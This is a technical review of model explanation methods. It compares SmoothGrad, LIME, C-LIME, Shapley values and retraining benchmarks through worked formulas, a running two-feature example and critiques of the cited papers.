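One theoretical paper denies that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. Seo and colleagues, in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series and average the result. The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric. With g for the vanilla gradient and Δ for the sum of the second derivatives over all features, their formula simplifies to

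SG = g + (σ²/2)Δg + (σ⁴/8)Δ²g + …

Seo and colleagues looked for a term that represents smoothing and found only the original gradient and higher-order derivatives. They concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make gradient of score function smooth".

The algebra is right but the conclusion doesn't follow, because this sum is the Taylor series of the smoothed gradient. The smoothing comes from the higher-order terms together. The ripple from the previous section, 0.05 sin(50x₃), shows how. At x₃ = 0 its gradient is 2.5, and each application of Δ multiplies this by −2,500. With σ = 0.02 the series is

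2.5 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.021 + …) = 2.5 × 0.607

The higher-order terms cancel about 40% of the ripple's slope here and essentially all of it when σ = 0.5. The expansion is therefore consistent with the smoothed-model identity.

The series is of little use for calculation. For feature 1 of the running example, it converges only when σ is below 1/8. At σ = 0.5, the first four partial sums are 0.0005, 0.065, 2.9 and 47, while the true score is 0.242. For a ReLU network, the higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula taken literally would make SmoothGrad equal to the vanilla gradient at every σ. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and rely on a smooth function being able to approximate them. They also say that the terms require too much computation in practice, so they ran no experiment to test the formula.

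### Noise as a filter

The ripple suggests another way to think about σ. A function can be written as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency. Differentiating a wave multiplies its size by its frequency ω, so the vanilla gradient exaggerates rapid fluctuations. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the wave by e^(−σ²ω²/2), which suppresses rapid fluctuations most. SmoothGrad does both, so it multiplies each wave by

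ω · e^(−σ²ω²/2)

This factor is largest at ω = 1/σ and small for very slow or very fast waves. With σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad responds most to waves that repeat about every 3.1 standard deviations of a feature, whereas the ripple repeats every 0.13.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) developed this account in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They argue that a single σ shows only one band of frequencies, and prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory rankings at different noise widths. The ranking reverses in the running example, where the squared scores are about 0.0000003 and 0.040 without noise, and 0.273 and 0.032 at σ = 0.5.

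However, their formula for SmoothGrad-Squared applies a similar filter to the squared gradients and wrongly predicts that noise with σ = 0.5 removes the ripple almost completely. The ripple's squared score at that noise level is still 3.13. The filter is exact for the signed average, which they analyse less.

Squaring the gradients before averaging them is useful for tabular data because positive and negative gradients can otherwise cancel when a feature has a U-shaped effect. This can happen when averaging over noisy copies of one row, just as it can when averaging over different rows. If a model's risk score is x² and a patient is at x = 0, the signed SmoothGrad score is zero at every noise level σ, while the squared score is 4σ². An analyst who suspects a U-shaped relationship should therefore check the squared version or plot the model's output against the feature.

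Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to avoid choosing σ by eye. One picks the width at which the filter overlaps most with the frequencies in the model. The other, SpectralLens, averages the squared scores over widths from 0 to 1. They tested both on photographs with a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how fast the class score falls. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared with the old rule of 10% of the input range scored 0.157, compared with 0.169 for SpectralLens and 0.187 for the optimised width, where lower is better. They report that the optimised width adapted better to a dataset of food photographs, so the case for either method rests more on consistency than on accuracy.

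Averaging over noise widths also requires choosing a range, and that choice can change which feature ranks higher. For the signed scores in the running example, averaging over σ from 0 to 1 gives 0.170 for feature 1 and 0.176 for feature 2, while averaging from 0 to 2 gives 0.149 for feature 1 and 0.144 for feature 2.

### Simplicity against faithfulness

In a second paper from the same group, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much faithfulness to the original model is lost through smoothing. They define an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed models, summed over the data. They measure the complexity of a picture's explanation by its average spatial frequency, which is high for a speckled map. Because the gap is hard to compute for many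 methods, they use the change in this average frequency as a stand-in.

| Network | Complexity, vanilla gradient | Complexity, SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design, smoother activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The first two networks trained on a small subset of ImageNet and the last two on the full set. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and ViT-B16 is a transformer. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation before training made the vanilla gradient simpler than SmoothGrad could make it for the ReLU network. Much of the speckle therefore came from the network's design, and someone who is free to train a new model can reduce it by using a smoother activation, then explain that model directly instead of a smoothed version of it.

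The vanilla gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so using this measure means taking the slope at the exact input as the truth. This suits someone who wants that slope, but for the doctor asking about half a standard deviation, the more relevant answer would score as less faithful. The gap is meaningful for a table, but spatial frequency is not, because the order of the columns is arbitrary.

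### Setting σ from the range of the data

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce AdaptGrad in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*. It chooses σ so that few noisy copies fall outside the range of the data. When they applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 photographs with σ set to 20% of the range, 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside it. They regard the gradients at such values as meaningless.

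Their rule gives each feature its own noise width. It takes the distance from the feature's value to the nearer end of the range and divides it by a number that depends on a confidence level c:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, which describes areas under the normal curve. At the recommended c = 0.95, the divisor is 2.24, which keeps at least 97.5% of the values in range. This is stricter than the setting's name suggests.

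In a table with 1,000 rows, the running example's features would typically range from about −3.25 to 3.25. Applying the rule to each column separately gives σ = 1.23 for feature 1 and 1.45 for feature 2, and scores of 0.149 and 0.113. These widths are much larger than any needed to study small changes, because they depend only on each column's extremes.

The rule also sets σ to zero for any value at either end of its feature's range. A one-hot column contains only such values, so it sensibly gets no noise. But the applicant with the highest income in the table also gets no noise on income, while an applicant in the middle gets a lot. Their scores then describe neighbourhoods of very different sizes, so the analyst can't fairly compare them.

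In tests on photographs, AdaptGrad's maps were concentrated on fewer pixels than SmoothGrad's. With the VGG16 network, for example, the sparseness score was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the vanilla gradient. The score measures how readable a map is, but a sparse map can still highlight the wrong pixels. Zhou and colleagues concede that the confidence level is an "empirical" choice, so the rule replaces one setting with another.

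### Noise that leaves the data

Staying within each column's range doesn't guarantee realistic rows, because independent noise ignores the correlations between columns. The table shows how often two features with a correlation of 0.9 differ by more than 1.34 in noisy copies of real rows:

| σ | Copies that differ by more than 1.34 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
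| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 64% |

In permutation importance, 34% of shuffled rows exceed the limit, and SmoothGrad at σ = 1 relies on unrealistic rows slightly more than that. The small noise widths that suit questions about measurement error produce fairly few unrealistic rows.

These rows distort the explanation only if the model is wrong about them. Suppose a trained network's output contains an error of 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1.34), which is zero except when feature 1 exceeds feature 2 by more than 1.34. This affects about one real row in 700, so an accuracy test would barely detect it. For a row with x₁ = x₂, the error doesn't change the vanilla gradient, but it adds 0.06 to feature 1's SmoothGrad score at σ = 0.5 and 0.34 at σ = 1, and subtracts the same amounts from feature 2's. Drawing more copies would not remove this distortion, only estimate it more precisely.

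Mehrpanah and colleagues list the same weakness among the limitations of their framework, because independent Gaussian noise does not reflect the structure of the data. The correlated noise described in the previous section avoids most of this problem.

### Retraining tests on images

None of this theory shows whether smoothing finds the features that matter. The best-known attempt to test it is the image benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, which they call ROAR, for "RemOve And Retrain". It works as follows:

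1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better ranking.

Without retraining, a network does badly on altered images simply because it wasn't trained on any. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed from ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.5%.

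Across three image datasets, vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Averaging them over 15 noisy copies of each image with ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, and often did worse than a single gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. This may be partly because a signed ranking puts pixels with strong negative slopes last. But squaring a single gradient beat the random ranking only slightly, so the sign can't explain most of the improvement.

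Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, later gave a reason to doubt these rankings. Blurring a finished attribution map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing pixels in connected patches destroys more of a picture than removing the same number of scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after erasing a random half of the pixels but 28% after erasing one random rectangle of the same area. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of their maps.

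This bias doesn't carry over to tables, because columns have no neighbours to form patches with, but another example by Song and colleagues does. Suppose two features are independent coin flips and the label equals feature 1. A faithful attribution ranks first whichever feature a given model relies on, which might be the useless feature 2. A fake attribution always ranks feature 1 first, regardless of the model. ROAR scores the fake one higher, since removing feature 1 always destroys the information about the label. An attribution can therefore score well by reflecting the data instead of the model, which matters for the versions of ROAR that researchers have since run on tables.

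### The 2018 sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* sets a less demanding requirement, that an explanation should change when the model does. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Another trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its explanations with those of the network trained on the true labels.

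The summary of results lists gradients and GradCAM, a method specific to image networks, as passing both tests, but doesn't mention SmoothGrad. According to the discussion of the shuffled-label test, SmoothGrad's maps change substantially, as the vanilla gradient's do. The discussion of the random-weight test includes no separate conclusion about SmoothGrad.

In a linear model, SmoothGrad responds fully to any change in the weights, but in a nonlinear model its sensitivity depends on σ. If the 8 in the running example becomes 1, feature 1's vanilla gradient at the input rises from 0.0005 to 0.176, while its SmoothGrad score at σ = 10 stays at 0.020.

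## LIME and Shapley values, and when LIME equals SmoothGrad

LIME and Shapley values are the two perturbation methods that tabular benchmarks usually test. Both explain one prediction by running the model on altered copies of a row. They need no gradients, so they also work on tree models. A simplified version of LIME gives the same scores as SmoothGrad if the model is continuous and the sample is large, but the version most people install gives different scores.

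### LIME: a linear model fitted around one row

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that a simple model can describe a complicated classifier near one input. LIME creates altered copies z of the input, records the classifier's output f(z) for each, and fits a linear model g by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the input and Ω(g) penalises models with many features. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no linear model may be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and reporting that as well.

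The default version for tables adds a step that changes what the coefficients mean. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe it for numeric features:

1. Split each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. For each copy, pick a bin at random for every feature separately, and draw a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution.
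3. Record a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the original row, and a 0 for each feature that didn't.
4. Weight each copy by e^(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of 0s and ν is a width, set to √(0.75d) for d features.
5. Fit the linear model to the outputs using only the 0s and 1s. The default is 5,000 copies and a ridge penalty (a penalty on squared coefficients) that is too small to matter.

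A coefficient therefore estimates how much higher the output is when the feature is in its current bin than when it is in another, which is not a slope. The explanation is also not very local, because a copy with every feature in a different bin still gets a weight of e^(−2/3) = 0.51, about half that of a copy with every feature in its original bin.

For a model that adds up one term per feature, the weights cancel out, and Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a feature's coefficient simplifies to the average of its term in the bin containing the input minus the mean of the term's averages in the other bins. In the running example, f(x) = 0.5Φ(8x₁) + 0.5Φ(x₂), the quartiles are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. At the input (0.5, 0), feature 1 is in the third bin, where its term averages 0.474. The averages in the other three bins are 0, 0.026 and 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.474 − 0.175 = 0.30.

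Feature 2's value, 0, is exactly on the boundary between two bins. In a real sample, the median would be slightly above or below zero. The coefficient is −0.08 if the median is above zero and +0.08 if it is below, so its sign depends on which rows happened to be in the training data.

With five bins instead of four, the coefficients are 0.31 and 0. The second is 0 because feature 2 is now in the middle bin and the effects of the bins on either side cancel. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this cancellation on a linear model with ten features. For a row near the centre of the data, switching from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero, whatever the model's weights. They also found that changing the width ν can reverse the sign of a coefficient in a model that isn't additive. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed that poor settings can hide a feature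 the model uses in a simplified version of LIME.

Two rows in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling error. Feature 1 therefore scores 0.30 both at x₁ = 0.01, where its slope is 1.6, and at x₁ = 0.67, where its slope is nearly zero. A tiny move across a bin boundary can change the explanation completely.

### Shapley values: credit averaged over orderings

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. A sampling estimate works as follows:

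1. Draw a random row from the data and a random ordering of the features.
2. Starting from that row, replace its values one at a time with those of the row to explain, in the chosen order.
3. Credit each feature with the change in the output when its value goes in.
4. Repeat many times and average each feature's credit.

Papers on Shapley values call each ordering a permutation, the second sense of the word mentioned earlier.

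The exact value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over all sets of features that don't include i. The value function v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep the values of the row to explain and the others vary as they do in the data. The factor in square brackets is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

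In the running example, the average output is 0.5. Setting feature 1 to 0.5 raises it to 0.75, and setting feature 2 to 0 leaves it unchanged, because feature 2's term equals its average there. The order of these steps makes no difference, so the Shapley values are 0.25 and 0. Integrated Gradients gave the same values from a baseline of (0, 0), but only because each term's value at zero happens to equal its average.

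In this model, a feature's Shapley value is its term minus the term's average, so the mean squared Shapley value over all rows is the term's variance. The feature's permutation importance under squared loss is twice that variance. Feature 1, for example, has a mean squared Shapley value of 0.0555 and a permutation importance of 0.111. This relationship depends on the model being additive and correct.

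### Correlated features and the cost of exact values

When features are correlated, v(S) can be defined in two ways. The marginal version draws the missing features independently of the ones already set, which produces the same kind of impossible rows as shuffling. The conditional version draws them from rows that resemble the input on those set features.

If the features of the running example had a correlation of 0.9, the marginal Shapley values would still be 0.25 and 0, but the conditional ones would be 0.29 and −0.04. Someone who knows only that feature 1 is 0.5 would expect feature 2 to be about 0.45, so its actual value of 0 lowers the prediction.

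The conditional version can also credit a feature that the model ignores. For the model f = x₁ at the input (1, 1), with the same correlation, feature 1 gets 0.55 and feature 2 gets 0.45, because knowing feature 2 helps to guess feature 1. This is a serious flaw for an auditor who wants to know what a model uses. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe the opposite risk with the marginal version in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. A dishonest developer can train a classifier to recognise the artificial rows and give harmless-looking outputs on them, while treating real people unfairly.

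Exact computation is rarely practical. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets S. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates all the values at once with a weighted regression. As in LIME, each copy is a list of 1s for features that keep their value and 0s for features that vary. The difference is in the weights. A copy with s features kept out of d gets the weight

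(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With four features, the weight is 0.25 when one or three features keep their values and 0.125 when two do. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, so the software treats them as constraints. The constant must equal the average prediction, and the Shapley values must add up to the rest.

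Sarpong and Commey note that a regression over all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values, but that the default v still treats the features as independent. In Lundberg and Lee's comparison, KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling orderings did to reach similar accuracy. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), replacing the regression weights with LIME's usual weights reversed the direction of the estimated effects for one decision tree.

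Sampling orderings is more efficient if each one is paired with its reverse. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that, for a given v, one such pair is enough for exact values when features interact at most two at a time, because each of two interacting features comes after the other once and they share the credit equally. The average over data rows still has sampling error. With 1,000 random rows in the running example, the standard errors are 0.0075 and 0.0046.

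### A local explanation with a global reference

Shapley values explain one row but compare it with the whole dataset. Feature 1's value is 0.25 at both x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 3, although the second input is much further from the switch. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that, on a model with a jump, both LIME and SHAP (the usual software for Shapley values) gave constant attributions on each side of the jump, however close the input was to it.

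Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to reference rows near the input. With a width of 0.5, feature 1's score in the running example falls from 0.25 to 0.053, because most nearby rows are on the same side of the switch. Feature 2's score stays at zero. Feature 1's original score comes from comparing the applicant with everyone, and its new score from comparing the applicant with similar applicants, so neither is more correct.

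They also criticise local linear fits, using the model

f(x) = 2x₂² if x₁ > 0, and −x₂² otherwise

At x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = 2, raising feature 2 lowers the output, with a slope of −4. But with σ = 0.5, 42% of the noisy copies have x₁ > 0, where the slope is +8. The average slope is +1.05, so SmoothGrad gets the direction of feature 2's effect wrong for that row. The simplified LIME described next makes the same error.

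### The theorem that links LIME and SmoothGrad

Agarwal and colleagues define a simpler method called C-LIME, for continuous LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. It uses no bins or penalty, and it doesn't weight the copies because the noise already makes those near the input more common.

Their main theorem states that with unlimited samples and the same noise, both methods give

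Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a noisy copy of the input x and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. When every feature gets independent noise of width σ, this is the covariance formula from the SmoothGrad section.

The proof handles the two methods separately. C-LIME looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

E[(w·a + b − f(a))²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Substituting this into the condition for w gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the formula. The formula is the standard linear regression solution and holds for any function with finite variance, including a tree.

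For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which is easiest to see with one feature. Let p be the normal density of the noisy copies around x. Its derivative is p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ². Therefore

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a) p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) p(a) da

The last step uses integration by parts to move the derivative from p to f. The last integral is the average gradient, so dividing by σ² gives SmoothGrad.

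That step fails if f has jumps. If f jumps by J at a point c, the correct result is

cov(a, f(a))/σ² = average gradient + J · p(c)

with one extra term for each jump. For a function that steps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.5 from the input, with σ = 0.5, the average gradient is 0 and the extra term is φ(1)/0.5 = 0.484. SmoothGrad returns 0 and C-LIME returns 0.484. The tree from earlier sections has a jump half as high, so its C-LIME score is 0.242.

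Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it requires the function to be absolutely continuous. The flaw is easy to overlook because the theorem holds for every network in their experiments.

### Which LIME the theorem covers

Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, takes the theorem to suggest that the difference between perturbation and gradient methods is, on average, not a meaningful one. That goes much too far. The theorem covers one perturbation method, which few people use, and it requires the same noise for both. The running example shows how little it implies for the others:

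| Method at (0.5, 0) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| Default LIME, four bins | 0.30 | −0.08 or +0.08 |
| LIME with five bins | 0.31 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows contain slopes and the other three contain differences in output, so only the rankings and signs are comparable. The scores for feature 1 are similar across the table only by coincidence. At σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME would both give it 0.009.

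Adding a ridge penalty to C-LIME changes the formula to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty per sample. When every column has the same noise variance σ², the penalty multiplies every score by σ²/(σ² + λ), so the ranking stays the same. A total penalty of 1, the default in common software, gives λ = 0.002 with 500 samples. This shrinks the scores by less than 1% at σ = 0.5 but by 17% at σ = 0.1.

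The image version of LIME switches whole patches of the image on and off. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch.

### How quickly the explanation can change

Agarwal and colleagues use the theorem to show that C-LIME and SmoothGrad are both stable. They argue that if the gradient is never larger than G, moving the input by a distance t changes the explanation by at most Gt/(2σ). This limit decreases as the noise σ increases, and it doesn't depend on the number of features.

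The constant in the stated limit is too small. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient is never larger than 1 and SmoothGrad's score is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1. Near zero, the score changes at a rate of 0.80/σ, which is above the stated maximum of 0.5/σ. The proof drops a factor of two when it converts the difference between two probability densities into a standard distance. Restoring that factor gives a limit of Gt/σ, and the qualitative conclusion still holds.

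The limit is also loose in practice. In the running example with σ = 0.5, the corrected limit is 3.2 per unit of distance, but feature 1's smoothed score changes by at most 0.46 per unit. Its vanilla gradient changes by up to 7.7 per unit.

None of this applies to default LIME, whose explanation can jump at the edge of a bin. The limit also holds only with unlimited samples.

### How many samples each method needs

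For SmoothGrad, the sufficient number of samples in the SmoothGrad section grows only with the logarithm of the number of features d. For C-LIME, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it is enough to use

n ≥ C · d ln(d/δ) / min(eσ², eσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

when the output is between −1 and 1. Here e is the acceptable error, δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, ‖x‖ the length of the input vector and C an unspecified constant. The required number grows slightly faster than d, and also grows when σ becomes very small or very large.

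The dependence on ‖x‖ is an artefact of the proof, which uses the formula for a regression without a constant. C-LIME's regression has a constant, so moving the origin cannot change its slopes. For a row of average values, where ‖x‖ = 0, the sample-size formula would require infinitely many samples. It is best to treat that formula as a rough worst case and rely on the experiments.

The experiments used three datasets with only numeric features:

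- 1,000 simulated rows with two features, in two clusters centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1)
- 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features, where the task was to predict bankruptcy
- 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features after processing, where the task was to predict a purchase

They trained the small ELU networks described earlier on each dataset and explained every test row with both methods at σ = 1. They then summed the absolute differences between the two explanations across features. The average difference fell as the number of samples grew, and the explanations nearly matched by about 100 samples on all three datasets.

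The reported test accuracy on the simulated data was 99.5%. With those centres and a variance of 1 in each direction, no classifier can exceed about 92%, so either the figure or the description of the data is wrong. The error probably has little effect on the comparison, which doesn't use the labels.

To measure stability, the researchers drew ten neighbours of each test row, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. SmoothGrad changed less than C-LIME with the same number of samples and levelled off sooner. The two methods give identical explanations in the limit, so this gap can only come from sampling error. On the bankruptcy data, smaller values of σ made both methods settle faster, contrary to the formula. The researchers attribute this to the formula's worst-case assumptions. Both methods settled more slowly on a network with 86%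 accuracy than on one with 96%.

SmoothGrad isn't always the steadier of the two. The table shows standard errors in the running example with 500 samples and σ = 0.5:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| C-LIME | 0.013 | 0.010 |

SmoothGrad's error for a feature depends only on how much that feature's slope varies, which is a lot for feature 1 and very little for feature 2. C-LIME's error depends on everything the linear fit misses, so feature 1's switch also adds noise to feature 2's score. SmoothGrad should have the smaller error when there are many features and gentle slopes, as in small ELU networks, but C-LIME's can be smaller when there are a few steep switches.

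The comparison also favours SmoothGrad because it gives both methods the same number of samples, even though a gradient takes more computation than a prediction. With the same amount of computation, an analyst could give C-LIME several times as many samples.

### Smoothing a tree

The covariance formula uses only predictions, so it also works for a random forest or boosted trees. The analyst applies it with C-LIME by adding noise to the row, recording the predictions and fitting a linear regression. For the tree in the running example, 500 predictions give feature 1 a score of 0.242 with a standard error of about 0.016.

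A tree's smoothed output can also be calculated exactly. The tree predicts a constant in each leaf, so its smoothed output is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by the probability that a noisy copy lands in that leaf. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (Liu, Luong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. A leaf is a box with a lower and upper limit for each feature. If the noise is normal and independent across features, the probability of landing in the box is the product of the probabilities that each feature falls within its limits. The smoothed output is differentiable, so its slope can be calculated without sampling. For the example tree, the slope is again 0.242.

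The calculation visits every leaf, whereas an ordinary prediction follows one path down each tree. If the model is a sum of trees, the analyst can add up each tree's slope. The trees in a boosted classifier usually sum to a logit, so this method explains the smoothed logit and not the probability. C-LIME can explain either the logit or the probability.

Liu and colleagues smooth forests to improve predictions of numeric outcomes, not to explain them. They report better accuracy across their test datasets, especially small ones. They argue that smoothing reflects uncertainty about where a tree's thresholds should be, since moving the input slightly has the same effect as moving the thresholds. In their simplest case, with one true threshold, no noise in the labels and n rows spread evenly within a distance w of the threshold, the error in the estimated threshold is typically about w/n. For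 1,000 rows and w = 1, that is 0.001. Noise with σ = 0.5 is hundreds of times larger, so a C-LIME score at that width describes the neighbourhood of the row and gives almost no information about uncertainty in the threshold.

A smoothed slope can still hide the steps in a tree's output. At this input, a small change to feature 1 does not change the original tree's prediction. The score of 0.242 is useful only for questions about changes of around half a standard deviation.

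### Eight methods as linear fits

Han and colleagues extend the connection beyond SmoothGrad and C-LIME. They describe eight methods as ways to fit a linear model to the classifier around one input, which they call local function approximation. The methods differ in how they alter the input and what the linear model has to match.

| Method | How it alters the input | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
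| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Vanilla gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the row by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the row by a number close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME (without bins) | Sets random features to zero | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
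| Occlusion | Sets one feature to zero | Change in output |

The methods disagree even when the software works correctly because they fit the same model over different sets of inputs. This explanation doesn't cover default tabular LIME, because its linear model takes bins as inputs while the classifier takes numbers. It also doesn't cover permutation importance.

To choose between the methods, Han and colleagues propose a test they call model recovery. If the classifier is linear, the explanation should return its weights. On continuous data, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the vanilla gradient pass, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3, the first three give 0.1 and the other five give 0.3. For continuous features, they therefore recommend the first three, and for features that are either 0 or 1, they recommend LIME,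 KernelSHAP or occlusion. They found none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete features, such as counts.

The recommendation depends on what counts as recovery. If a rejected applicant asks how much income contributed, the right answer is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and a sensible baseline, which is 0.3. The test is a good reason not to read Shapley values as slopes, but a weak reason to avoid them. The objection to switching features on and off is stronger in another case. If the output contains sin(wx) and wx equals π, the term is zero both at the input and when the feature is set to zero, so LIME and KernelSHAP with a zero baseline miss it. Shapley value calculations usually avoid this problem by drawing replacement values from the data.

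Most real tables mix all these kinds of columns, so no single method in the list suits the whole row. Han and colleagues tested only continuous features, using a World Health Organization life expectancy dataset (2,938 rows and 20 features) and a dataset of home-equity credit applications (9,871 rows and 24 features). One experiment altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be little if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient did best. Anyone comparing explanation methods can therefore favour one group unintentionally through the choice of how to alter the features.

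Recovering a linear model is also of limited help to someone who doesn't know whether the model is linear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about a complex model unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The scores 0.242 and 0.178 are equally consistent with the running example and with a linear model that has those weights.

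Measuring the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME, distinguishes these two cases. At σ = 0.5, C-LIME's linear model explains 66% of the variation in the running example's output, but it would explain all of it if the model being explained were linear. The same two slopes fit the gradients far less well, as shown earlier, because the slope at any one point is harder to predict than the change in output over half a standard deviation.

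## How far the methods agree on one classifier

Permutation importance describes a whole dataset and a gradient describes one row, but under certain conditions the average squared gradient limits how large the permutation importance can be.

### The bound that links gradients and permutation scores

Suppose the features are independent and the model outputs the true probability of the label. Its errors then average to zero at every input, so under squared loss the rise in loss after shuffling feature j is the mean squared change in the output:

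PIⱼ = E[(f(X) − f(X′))²]

For fixed values of the other features, the original and shuffled values of feature j are two independent draws from the same distribution. The outputs for two such draws have an expected squared difference of twice their variance, so

PIⱼ = 2 · E[Var(f | other features)]

The Poincaré inequality limits that variance. For a standard normal variable Z and a smooth function g, Var(g(Z)) ≤ E[g′(Z)²]. Applying this to each feature in turn gives the bound from the section on gradients:

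PIⱼ ≤ 2 · E[(∂f/∂xⱼ)²]

In the running example, feature 1 has a score of 0.111 and a bound of 0.448, and feature 2 has a score of 0.042 and a bound of 0.046. The score equals the bound only when the output is a straight line in the feature. Feature 2's bound is tight because its curve is nearly straight across most rows, while feature 1's steep switch makes its bound loose. Doubling the steepness halves the width of the switch but quadruples the squared slope inside it, so the bound roughly doubles. The score hardly changes, because most rows already lie on the flat parts. If the 8 in the formula were 800, feature 1's bound would be 45 and its score 0.125.

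For a tree, the inequality fails completely, because a gradient of zero in almost every row would give a "bound" of zero.

Putting SmoothGrad scores into the formula doesn't give a valid bound either, because those scores are gradients of the smoothed model. With a noise width of σ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.103 and 0.039, slightly below the actual permutation scores. The values are close by coincidence, since σ = 1 gives 0.045 and 0.028.

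The bound can also fail if the model underestimates an effect. Suppose a strong penalty on large weights leaves a linear model with a weight of β on a standardised, independent feature whose correct weight is 2β. The feature's permutation importance is 4β², but the formula gives a bound of only 2β².

Engineers who analyse simulation models divide E[Var(f | other features)] by the total variance of the output to get the total Sobol index, the share of the variance that involves a feature. In the running example, the indices are 0.73 and 0.27. Under the conditions above, permutation importance is the total Sobol index times twice the output's variance, so the two rank features identically. Sobol and Kucherenko linked the index to squared gradients in 2009, and newer papers such as *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) continue this work.

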